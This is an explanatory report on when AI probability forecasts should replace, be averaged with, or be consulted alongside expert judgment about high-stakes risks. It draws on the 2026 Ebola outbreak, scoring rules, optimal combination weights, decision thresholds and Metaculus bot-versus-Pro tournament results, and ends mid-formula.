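# When AI forecasts should replace expert judgment about high-stakes risks

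## The forecasters, the scores and what makes a risk high-stakes

A probability forecast states how likely a future event is, from 0 to 100%. Governments, insurers and central banks use such forecasts to decide what to prepare for, and they have usually asked people who study the subject, such as epidemiologists for outbreaks, regional analysts for wars and economists for recessions. In the past few years, programmers have also built forecasting systems from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best of these systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on public events a few weeks or months away, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. They are also very cheap to use. It is harder to say whether they should replace experts on pandemics, wars,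 financial crises or dangerous AI, because those risks differ in several ways from the events on which the systems were tested.

On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine or medicine. Three weeks later, a health ministry in East Africa could consult *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026), an estimate by epidemiologists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of how bad it could get. They started each simulated outbreak from one infected person and let every infected person pass the virus to a random number of others. They kept 500 simulations that matched an assumed 50 deaths by 24 May and ran them forward to 22 August. The outbreak reached 20,000 cases in 65% of the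 simulations if health workers isolated only 20% of the sick, in 17% if they isolated 50%, and in 1% if they isolated 70%.

So the ministry has three numbers and must work out for itself which one applies. ABC News' *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (2026) quoted the CDC's incident manager, Satish Pillai, as saying that isolation seemed to be towards the lower end, which suggests that the 65% applies. That figure also depends on the assumed death count, and rises to 76% if the count is 100 deaths by 24 May.

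AI systems also forecast this outbreak. According to the WHO Foundation's *Why AI Will Speed up the Next Ebola Response*, an AI-enabled warning system at the World Health Organization (WHO) put the chance of spread to Uganda at 80% on 15 May. Uganda declared its outbreak that same day, so the warning can't have given much time to prepare, and one correct forecast at 80% is weak evidence of any forecaster's accuracy. In a two-week contest for AI systems, Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts, asked how many deaths Africa CDC would attribute to the outbreak in Ituri Province by 31 May. According to Metaculus' *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026), the combined forecast of 34 entrants was 187, and the answer was 301. A ministry could also run its own system. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes an AI agent for outbreak warning whose forecasts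 improved on the second-best method by an average of 9.68% on Chinese surveillance data and 14.04% on American data. Those results don't show how it would perform against the ministry's own epidemiologists.

WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 5,794 confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 26 August, four days after the end date of the CDC's simulations. That is far below 20,000, but it doesn't show that the 65% forecast was wrong, because the simulations counted every case and WHO's figure includes only confirmed ones. *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), from the EU's disease-control agency, ECDC, cites a model that put infections up to 13 June at between 3.0 and 10.2 times the reported number. If that ratio still held in August, the true total was between about 17,000 and 59,000, so it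 could have been above or below 20,000. Isolation may also have improved over the summer, in which case the 65% no longer applied.

### Experts, good forecasters and machines

A subject expert is someone with professional knowledge of the field a question is about, whatever their record at forecasting. The definition leaves out forecasting record because the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts can forecast poorly in their own field. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and where it would lead. He collected economic and political predictions that were specific enough to check, from a growing range of experts, and waited to see how they turned out. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that the specialists had barely beaten chance.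 Ten years later, in *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner described a select group of people who did forecast well, whom Tetlock called superforecasters. The 2005 result is about politics and economics, so it does not show that an epidemiologist with a transmission model and fresh case counts is guessing.

A superforecaster is a person chosen for a proven record of accuracy. Metaculus chooses its Pros the same way. Many comparisons of AI with "experts" use this kind of forecaster. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the experts are Metaculus users with good track records, who may have no special knowledge of the subject. Studies that do recruit subject experts may lack a group of non-experts to compare them with. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), a case study of public-health experts forecasting infectious disease, had no such group,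 so it could not separate the value of knowing public health from the value of being a good forecaster. The experts' forecasts also had a narrower spread than a computational model's, which the study presents as a sign of overconfidence.

Human forecasts can also come from crowds and prediction markets. Metaculus takes a median of everyone's forecasts on a question, giving more weight to recent ones. This median beats most of the individuals who contribute to it because some of their errors cancel. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out, say, a dollar if the event happens, and a price of 30 cents is taken as a 30% chance. Neither method is reliable on a question that few people follow. At one point the Metaculus estimate for confirmed Ebola cases by 1 September was 1,442, a quarter of what WHO had counted by 26 August.

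A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. An AI forecaster (or bot) is a language model with additions, usually web search, repeated runs and averaging. Forecasts from every type of human and AI forecaster still rarely appear side by side. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes close, with probabilities from subject experts, the Metaculus community and three commercial AI forecasters (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch). However, the expert figures cover only six events, and the forecasts have different dates.

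### From a question to a probability

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as estimating the probability that a question resolves "yes", using only information available before the forecast. The question needs a deadline and exact criteria for what counts as "yes". The simplest system calls a language model once and gets back a probability. A fuller system searches, reads the results and chooses what to look up next, repeating these steps until it has enough information.

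The model then gets the question, the criteria, the news summary and instructions. Metaculus, which has published the prompt for its in-house bots, tells the model that it is a professional forecaster in a job interview. It asks the model to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. It also reminds the model that the world mostly changes slowly. The model gives its forecast as a percentage on the last line of its reply.

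Most good systems do this several times, often with models from different companies, and take the median. Many then correct the result. Metaculus (2026), in a review of what works, recommends Platt scaling, in which the builder fits a curve to the bot's past forecasts and their outcomes, then uses it to make new forecasts more or less extreme. If past forecasts were too close to 50%, the curve might raise the odds to the power of 1.5, so that 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (odds of 8 to 1). On one set of yes-or-no questions, this kind of correction improved the bots' average Brier score, defined below, by 0.016. Some builders also set upper and lower limits on the forecasts. In a survey of bots in an autumn 2025 tournament, prize winners made about 28 model calls per question, and the top fifteen spent about $1.40.

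Nothing in this sequence models how a virus spreads, unless the search finds such a model. In June 2026 it might well have found the CDC's model. An AI estimate that relies on the epidemiologists' report is a much weaker second opinion than it appears to be. Xu and colleagues found no good evidence that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised forecasting models. They cite an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy the same or better. A language model can help with news that is not yet reflected in the case counts, such as a report of an outbreak in a new town.

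### Keeping score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Harford explains the typical superforecaster's result on the benchmark ForecastBench as equivalent to giving 68.9% to everything that then happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't, which is a Brier score of about 0.097.

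The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. Both are "proper" scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. Some simple scoring rules are not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability assigned to the right answer. Under that rule, someone forecasting whether a fair die will land on six would do better on average by saying 5% than by saying 17%, which is roughly the true probability.

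Suppose an epidemiologist and an AI forecaster answer three questions about an outbreak. Cases then pass 1,000 by the end of the month, and the border stays open. The virus also reaches a distant capital, which both had forecast as unlikely.

| Question | Outcome | Epidemiologist | AI | Brier, epidemiologist | Brier, AI | Log, epidemiologist | Log, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 cases? | Yes | 60% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.51 | −0.11 |
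| Border closed? | No | 40% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.51 | −0.11 |
| Virus in the capital? | Yes | 10% | 1% | 0.81 | 0.98 | −2.30 | −4.61 |
| Average | | | | 0.38 | 0.33 | −1.11 | −1.61 |

The AI forecaster wins on the Brier score but loses on the logarithmic score. The Brier penalty on a question can't exceed 1, so when an unexpected event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance is penalized only slightly more than one who gave it 10%. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and it is twice as large for the 1% forecast as for the 10% forecast.

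To calculate a head-to-head score, Metaculus takes each team's median forecast, subtracts one team's log score from the other's on each question both answered, multiplies by 100 and averages the results. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. In the example, the AI forecaster's score is about −50. Dividing by 100 and taking the exponential gives about 0.61, which means that the AI gave the actual outcomes, on a geometric average, about 0.61 times the probability that the epidemiologist did. Metaculus treats this as a paired comparison, so unlike a raw average, it still works when one season's questions are harder than the last.

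A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in five of the events given a 20% chance should occur. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and the three above are too few to judge it. Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. A ministry adviser who answers every question with the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without ever warning anyone of a heightened risk, so a good forecaster also has to depart from the average when there is reason to.

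### How a high-stakes risk differs from a tournament question

Typical questions in the Metaculus bot tournament of spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. All of them resolved between January and May. The risks that worry governments are rarer. After a laboratory technician in Siberia died of plague in October 2026, Sentinel, a team of superforecasters, estimated a 0.7% chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next twelve months, with a range from 0.1% to 2.0% (Alexander, 2026, *Top Forecasters On The Plague*). The outcome will do little to show whether 0.1% or 2.0% was more accurate, because checking such forecasts properly takes a very large number of them.

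Scores built for tournaments distinguish poorly between small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² worse than the best attainable. Calling a 1% risk 0.1% adds 0.00008 to the expected score, while calling a coin toss 60% adds 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. A forecaster could understate the probability of every catastrophe tenfold and still rank first on Brier score. The logarithmic score does better, with expected penalties of about 0.014 and 0.020 for the same two errors, but most of the penalty for understating the risk comes in the one case in a hundred when the disaster happens. Metaculus also accepts no yes-or-no forecast below 0.1%, and a bot whose builder has set a 2% minimum can express only the very top of Sentinel's range.

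Many of these risks also develop slowly. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus' questions are all short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound. Builders improve their bots by checking forecasts against outcomes, and the outcome of a question about the next thirty years will come too late to help.

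A ministry has to weigh errors by their consequences, whereas a tournament may count an error about car deliveries as heavily as one about an epidemic. If preparing for an outbreak costs $1 million and would save $200 million if the outbreak came, preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. Sentinel's central estimate is above that threshold and the bottom of its range is below it, so a difference that barely changes a forecaster's score can determine whether the ministry should prepare.

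Finally, a warning can alter the risk it describes. The CDC published its projections to get more patients isolated, and if that worked, the 65% was bound to look wrong. Its model also left out changes in people's behaviour, such as avoiding the sick. Forecasts of the 2014 West African epidemic are hard to judge for the same reason. Akst reported in *Study: Ebola Predictions Overstated* that some projections had reached 1.4 million cases, against 25,178 by the following April. The count alone cannot show how much of that gap came from bad modelling and how much from a response that the projections helped to bring about.

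### Replace, combine, consult

A ministry that has an AI forecast and another forecast can use the AI's in three ways, ordered here from most deference to least. It can replace the other forecast and act on the AI's probability alone. It can combine the two in an average, using a weight fixed in advance. Or it can consult the AI by showing its probability to a person, who then decides.

Suppose the ministry will open an extra treatment centre if the chance of 20,000 cases is at least 50%. The epidemiologists' forecast is 65%, and the AI forecast, invented for this example, is 25%. If the ministry replaces the epidemiologists' forecast with the AI's, it uses 25% and does not open the centre. If it combines the two with equal weight, it gets 45% and still does not open the centre, but if it gives the epidemiologists 70% of the weight, it gets 53% and does. If it consults the AI, the result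 depends on how the official uses the forecast. She may trust it too much or ignore it. She may also ask why it is so low, find that it is based only on confirmed cases, and stay with 65%.

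## Theory: when a second forecast should replace the first and when it should only adjust it

Whether a ministry opens its treatment centre may depend on how it weights the epidemiologists' 65% against an AI's 25%. If it has kept both sets of forecasts on earlier questions, it can calculate which weight would have given the lowest Brier score. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) sets out this calculation and tries it on nearly 5,000 questions. The paper starts from a method of combining forecasts that J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published in 1969.

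### The best weight

In what follows, *g* is the existing forecast, *f* is the AI's forecast and *y* is the outcome (1 or 0). The existing forecast has an error of *e* = *g* − *y*, and the AI's forecast differs from the existing one by *d* = *f* − *g*. A mixed forecast starts at *g* and moves a fraction *w* of the way towards *f*, so it equals *g* + *wd*. The ministry ignores the AI if *w* = 0 and replaces the epidemiologists' forecast with the AI's if *w* = 1. In the treatment-centre example, *d* is 0.25 − 0.65 = −0.40.

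The mixed forecast has an error of *e* + *wd*. Writing E for an average over questions, its Brier score is

E[(*e* + *wd*)²] = E[*e*²] + 2*w*E[*de*] + *w*²E[*d*²].

The first term on the right is the existing forecast's own Brier score. As *w* varies, the whole expression traces a parabola, whose lowest point is at

*w** = −E[*de*] / E[*d*²].

At that weight the Brier score is lower than the existing forecast's by E[*de*]² / E[*d*²].

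E[*d*²] measures how far apart the two forecasts usually are. E[*de*] measures whether the AI's forecast tends to differ from the existing one in the right direction. If the existing forecast was too high and the AI's was lower, *e* is positive and *d* is negative, so their product is negative. The product is also negative when the existing forecast was too low and the AI's was higher. If the differences are unrelated to the existing forecast's errors, E[*de*] is zero and the AI's forecast should get no weight, however often it differs from the existing one. If E[*de*] is positive, the best weight is negative, and the ministry should move its forecast away from the AI's.

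Tiwari and colleagues distinguish two quantities that a simple accuracy ranking does not separate. The replacement advantage is the existing forecast's Brier score minus the AI's, which equals −2E[*de*] − E[*d*²], where *e* is the existing forecast minus the outcome and *d* is the AI's forecast minus the existing one. The combination value is the gain from the best mixture of the two forecasts, E[*de*]² / E[*d*²]. The replacement advantage is negative whenever the AI is the worse forecaster, but the combination value never is, because the mixture can give the AI a weight of zero.

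Suppose the existing forecast scores 0.080, E[*d*²] is 0.040 and E[*de*] is −0.008. The best weight is then 0.008 / 0.040 = 0.2, and the gain is 0.008² / 0.040 = 0.0016.

| Weight on the AI | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Existing forecast alone | 0.0800 |
| 0.2 | Best mixture | 0.0784 |
| 0.5 | Equal average | 0.0820 |
| 1 | AI alone | 0.1040 |

Although the AI forecast is 30% worse than the existing one, combining the two still improves the existing forecast by 2%. An equal average would have made it worse, however, so combining them is bad advice without a sensible weight.

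Because the parabola is symmetric about its lowest point, the AI's best weight also determines how the other options compare. The AI is more accurate than the existing forecast if its best weight is above 0.5. An equal average of the two is more accurate than the existing forecast if that weight is above 0.25, but less accurate than the AI alone if it is above 0.75. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) seems to give a real example of an average doing worse than the AI alone. In a tournament on the success of new ventures, combining the best human's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, which was lower than the model's own. This is evidence against simple averaging, but it doesn't show that the human's predictions should have had no weight.

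Replacing the existing forecast with the AI's loses no accuracy only when the best weight is exactly 1, meaning that the existing forecast adds nothing to the AI's. This is a much stronger condition than the AI being more accurate. If the best weight were 0.7 and E[*d*²] were still 0.040, the AI would be more accurate than the epidemiologists, but replacing them with it would give a Brier score 0.0036 worse than the best mixture. A ministry might accept that loss to save money if the epidemiologists' time were expensive.

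If two forecasters are equally accurate but their forecasts differ, the best average gives each a weight of 0.5. How much averaging helps depends on their error correlation, defined here as the average product of their errors divided by their shared Brier score. Averaging lowers the Brier score by 5% if the correlation is 0.9 and by 25% if it is 0.5. So if an AI is as accurate as a group of human forecasters, in theory it is better to average the two forecasts than to use either alone. The same calculation applies to averaging several AI models, which helps little if they all make the same mistakes.

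### A test on 4,974 questions

To find out whether such gains occur in practice, Tiwari and colleagues collected 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions and paired each with another forecast. For 2,941 questions, this was a price from the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold, and for 1,513 it was a crowd forecast. The other 520 concerned figures such as economic statistics and counts of conflict events, and for these they built the forecast from standard statistical models.

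They then asked two open-weight language models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family for a probability. The prompt gave the question, the date and the resolution criteria, but not the existing forecast, and the models could not search the web. To limit leakage, the researchers used only questions whose forecast date fell at least 31 days after the end of each model's training data.

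They replayed the questions in date order and fitted the weights for each one using only questions that had resolved by then. Each source of existing forecasts, such as Polymarket, had its own weights, which the method pulled towards a shared set when the source had little history. They also recalibrated the existing forecasts using past outcomes before the comparison, because otherwise the AI might have got credit for a correction that didn't need AI.

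The recalibrated existing forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0757. The best single model scored 0.0946, which is 24.94% worse, and the best mixture of the four models scored 0.0873, so a ministry choosing a replacement would have rejected all of them. But a mixture of the existing and AI forecasts scored 0.0732, which is 3.35% better than the recalibrated existing forecasts alone (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). Of several more elaborate ways of combining the forecasts, none beat this mixture by a statistically detectable margin.

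The gain depended heavily on which forecasts the AI was added to. It was 0.0004 on Polymarket, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.0037 on Manifold and 0.0048 on the forecasting site INFER. Tiwari and colleagues also sorted the market and crowd questions by how many people had taken part or how much they had traded. The AI models had an average combined weight of 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. A likely reason is that prices in a busy market already reflect most of the information a language model would use, although the study did not vary participation experimentally. If so, an AI forecast is most useful on neglected questions, such as those about an outbreak that few forecasters follow. For conflict events the estimated gain was fairly large, at 0.0059, but with only 72 questions the confidence interval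 included zero.

Showing the AI the existing forecast reduced what the AI could add to it. With that forecast in the prompt, the combination value fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072, even though the AI's own Brier score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979. The correlation between its forecasts and the existing ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84. Most likely the models moved towards the forecast they were shown, which made them more accurate but left them with less to add. So a ministry that plans to average the two forecasts should get the AI's before the AI sees the epidemiologists' number. It should also keep the AI from finding that number through search, which is harder if the epidemiologists have published it. An AI that has seen the existing forecast can still add something, though. In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which covers markets on whether companies will use certain words in earnings calls,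 the AI saw the market price, and a mixture of its forecast with that price still improved on the price.

### What the test leaves open

The four models were small or medium-sized and had no access to news, while the best bots with search came close to Metaculus' Pros in spring 2026. A stronger AI should make smaller errors, but the benefit of combining its forecasts with human ones may not grow in proportion. According to *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), earlier work by Jeddi and colleagues found that more accurate language-model forecasts also tend to correlate more with those of human crowds.

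The questions were also about past events, so the precautions against leakage reduce the risk but don't remove it. As a check, Tiwari and colleagues had set aside 1,173 questions from 2026. The gain on these was similar, at 0.0023, but its confidence interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, which includes zero. They had 947 separate events and estimate that a conclusive test would have needed about 1,800.

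*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports results for a stronger system, which searches the web repeatedly and averages ten forecasts. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. The best weighted average of the two gave the AI a weight of 0.33 and scored 0.106, better than either alone.

On an easier set of 76 market questions, by contrast, the AI did better than the market, scoring 0.075 against 0.097. The best weight on the AI was 0.87, but a mixture whose weights were fitted on the other questions scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone. The confidence interval for the weight ran from 0.42 to 1.00, so although these scores seem to favor replacing the market price, the data are also consistent with giving it half the weight. Both sets were backtests.

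### When the stakes set the threshold

A lower Brier score is useful to a ministry only if it leads to better decisions. Suppose protecting a city against an outbreak costs *C*, and an outbreak in an unprotected city would cost *L*. If the probability of an outbreak is *p*, going without protection costs *pL* on average, so protection is worth buying when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this way of costing errors to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. The rule assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. If protection prevented only half the loss, *p* would have to exceed 2*C*/*L*.

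Suppose protecting the city costs $2 million and an outbreak would cost $200 million, so the threshold for protection is a 1% risk. The epidemiologists put the risk at 0.5%, an expected loss of $1 million, which is too low to justify paying for protection. The AI's forecast is 2%, an expected loss of $4 million, which is high enough. If the epidemiologists are right, the ministry wastes $1 million on average by following the AI. If the AI is right, the ministry loses an extra $2 million on average by following the epidemiologists.

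As with other small probabilities, the difference barely affects the Brier score. Whichever forecaster is right, the other's expected score is worse by only (0.02 − 0.005)² = 0.000225, less than a tenth of the gain that Tiwari and colleagues measured from adding AI forecasts. An AI could therefore be given weight solely because it does well on questions with probabilities near 50%, while making the ministry's decisions about 1% risks worse.

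Flores and colleagues explain why, using a result from the 1960s. The Brier score is equivalent to the average loss from bad decisions over every threshold from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. Forecasts of 0.5% and 2% lead to different decisions only for thresholds between the two, which make up 1.5% of the range. The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100%, but it still averages over many that the ministry will never use.

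Flores and colleagues propose scoring forecasts only over the thresholds that matter. They tried this on models that predict breast cancer, because doctors disagree about whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. To score a model over that range, an evaluator raises every forecast below 1.66% to 1.66% and lowers every forecast above 3% to 3%. The evaluator then calculates the Brier score as usual, subtracts the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same adjustment, and divides by the width of the range. One model, modified to focus on the 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. Over the range that doctors use, its score was about 18% better than theirs.

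*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) calculates which users would save money by acting on one-day-ahead forecasts of unusually warm temperatures rather than on the long-run frequency. A single forecast helped only users whose threshold, the probability at which they should act, was between about 6% and 56%. A set of many forecasts, which can express small probabilities, helped users with thresholds from 1% to 71%. A user with a 2% threshold would have gained nothing from the single forecast, however accurate it was on average.

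Averaging two forecasts doesn't remove the problem. If the ministry gives the AI's 2% a weight of 0.2 and averages it with the 0.5% forecast, the result is 0.8%, which is below the 1% threshold and leaves the city unprotected. The AI's weight would have to be above one third for the average to exceed the threshold. If the ministry has fitted the weight mostly to questions about elections and share prices, it has little reason to trust that weight for this decision. More generally, Chen and Li (2026) argue in *Probability Contracts* that averaging two probability reports gives a better expected Brier score than picking one at random, but doesn't guarantee better decisions at any particular cost.

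A decision can easily flip when a forecast is near a threshold. In one test, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, so a system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Jev, an AI decision service, could either give a probability for a single event or divide probability between two options. In one case where the correct probability was about 69%, Jev gave 84% in the first format, which meant declining, and 97% in the second, which meant answering. The choice of format changed the action in 32.8% of 1,000 artificial problems.

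### Sending each case to one forecaster

A single weight applies equally to every question, but an AI may forecast border closures well and deaths poorly. One remedy is to fit a separate weight for each kind of question. Tiwari and colleagues found that using separate weights for each source, rather than one set for all, lowered the Brier score by 0.0011, a little under half of their total gain.

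Learned deferral sends each case to either the human or the AI. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes how the method developed from work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. Using past cases for which they know the AI's answer, the human's answer and the correct answer, developers train a second program, the router, to estimate whether the AI or the human is more likely to be wrong on a new case. They can also add a penalty for using the human's time, so that the router sends a case to a person only if the expected improvement outweighs that penalty.

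*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) uses chest X-rays that several people had read. It leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and trains only the router, which decides whether each X-ray goes to the AI, to a person, or to a person together with the AI's opinion. This router did better than the AI alone, people alone, people who always saw the AI's opinion, and a router without the third option. In forecasting, the third option corresponds to consulting the AI, and its value depends on how people respond to AI advice.

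A router can also follow written rules. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) instructs a language model to send questions to an AI by default and to a human only if they clearly fit one of a few listed patterns. The patterns describe questions on which lay people with internet access clearly beat the AI. Writing such a list still requires evidence of who did better on which questions.

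For probabilities, routing is a restricted form of averaging in which the AI's weight must be 0 or 1. If the best weight for the AI on some kind of question is 0.4, routing gives it 0 and loses whatever the AI could have added. So a ministry that has both forecasts should normally average them, using a separate weight for each kind of question. Routing makes more sense when the epidemiologists have time for only a few questions, or when the answers can't be averaged.

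*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) shows patterns that a router might use to choose between forecasts. It compared forecasts from ten leading models of late 2025, all with web search, with Kalshi prices at five points in the life of each of 150 prediction markets. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score 17% better than the market's just after opening and 83% worse just before closing. When the price was within 10 percentage points of 50%, Claude's score was 30% better than the market's. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, all ten models scored 69% to 168% worse than the market.

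When Claude's forecast differed from the market price by more than 20 percentage points, it was more accurate than the price in 81% of cases where the market was near 50%, but in only 20% where the market was close to certain. A router trained on these results would use the AI early and on uncertain questions, and the market price otherwise. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals and did not test such a rule on new markets. Still, their results give the ministry reason for caution, because a 1% risk falls in the group where every model was less accurate than the market.

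An AI's stated confidence may not show when its forecast should replace another. According to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), a human and a machine must meet two conditions to do better together than either does alone. They must tend to be more accurate when they are more confident, and their errors must differ. A router has a more specific task, because it must predict when the AI will beat the other forecaster. Tiwari and colleagues tested how well four models' stated confidence predicted when each would beat the existing forecast, using a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.46 and 0.50, while a prediction based on their results on earlier questions scored 0.68.

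Such a record takes time to build. Tiwari and colleagues' method gives the AI no weight until 150 questions have resolved. After that, a source with *n* resolved questions of its own gets a fraction *n* / (*n* + 50) of its weights from them and the rest from the shared set, so it needs 50 before its own history counts for half. A ministry that applied this formula to Ebola, with four past outbreaks on file, would take 7% of its weights from those outbreaks and 93% from other kinds of question. Decisions about small risks need a much longer record. If the true chance of an outbreak is 2%, it would take about 1,400 resolved cases before the expected difference in Brier score between a forecaster who always says 2% and one who always says 0.5% was twice its standard error.

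## Live tournaments between AI forecasters and top humans

A ministry can start its record with results from the live tournaments Metaculus has run since 2024. In these, bots and Metaculus's Pro forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. Because the outcomes can't leak, the tournaments provide the cleanest evidence of how the best AI forecasters compare with the best human ones. Metaculus first called the series AI Benchmarking and renamed it FutureEval in February 2026.

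### How FutureEval works

*FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) is Metaculus' analysis of the season that ran from January to April. Hobbyists, companies and Metaculus itself entered 173 bots, and the outside builders competed for $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus released a new question every two hours, day and night, and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer it.

Metaculus also drew 100 of the questions at random and gave them to ten Pros, who had three days for each. One question proved too ambiguous to score, which left 99. The Pros worked in a private tournament so the bots couldn't copy their forecasts.

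Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros had not been given and put the top ten on the bot team. Choosing the bots that did best on the questions both groups answered would have partly rewarded luck and made the team look better than it was. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. On a numeric question, where each forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of values, Metaculus averages the distributions. A negative head-to-head score means that the Pros were more accurate than the bots.

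The two teams worked under different conditions. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while each bot worked alone. However, the bots answered just before the question closed, so their news was at least as recent as the Pros'. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review from May, points out that human forecasters also use language models in their research. The comparison is therefore closer to one between bots and people with AI tools than to one between bots and unaided people.

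### From a clear loss to a near tie

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (estimated from the p-value) |

On a geometric average, the bots gave the actual outcomes 82% of the probability that the Pros did in the second quarter of 2025, and 99% in spring 2026. That change is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The smaller changes before it don't amount to a trend, because their intervals overlap heavily and the size of the bot team also changed. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* reports that the team had nine members in the third quarter of 2024 and only one in the fourth.

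The series has no comparison for autumn 2025, so it can't show when the bots caught up. In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* still described the Pros as ahead by a large margin in every quarter, although the spring tournament had ended in April with the two teams almost level. Anyone who used the latest published review to decide how far to trust AI forecasts could have been relying on results about a year old.

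*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. If the teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would appear by chance in about 94% of such tournaments. This does not mean that the teams are 93.5% likely to be equal. A tournament with few questions and noisy scores can easily give a high p-value even if one team is noticeably better. The summer interval in the table covers a range from the bots giving the actual outcomes about 6% less probability than the Pros did to giving them about 6% more.

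To show that two teams are equal for practical purposes, a tester must first decide how large a gap would matter, then check that the whole interval for the gap lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points either way, the spring result just passes and the summer result fails. With a margin of 3 points, both fail. Pooling the two seasons gives a gap of about −1, with an interval from −4 to 2. If the true gap were 1.25 points and scores varied as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take more than sixteen seasons at 99 questions a season.

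A gap of one point hardly matters on ordinary questions, but an average near zero is less reassuring for rare risks. Suppose one of the 99 questions had been about a disaster that the Pros gave a 1% chance and the bots 0.1%. If the disaster had happened, the bots would have lost 230 points on that question and 2.3 points from their season average, nearly twice the spring gap. If it hadn't, they would have gained less than 0.01 points on the average. So a season without a disaster cannot show which team was better at judging the chance of one.

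The teams also did well in different ways in the spring, which the scores don't show. The Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, a result with roughly a 1-in-100 chance if each team were equally likely to win each question. The bots nearly made up for it because many of their wins were larger. On those questions, the Pros must have given the actual outcome a much lower probability than the bots did. The bots could therefore be useful for warnings, but the published analysis doesn't show whether their large wins were on serious events or on things like petrol prices.

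### What averaging the two teams would have gained

By the reasoning in the previous section, averaging the forecasts of two equally accurate forecasters improves accuracy if their forecasts differ. By spring 2026 the two teams' forecasts no longer differed much. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, the standard deviation of the head-to-head score across questions fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026.

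If one team gives the actual outcome *r* times the probability that the other does, a simple average of their probabilities scores

100 × ln[(1 + *r*) / (2√*r*)]

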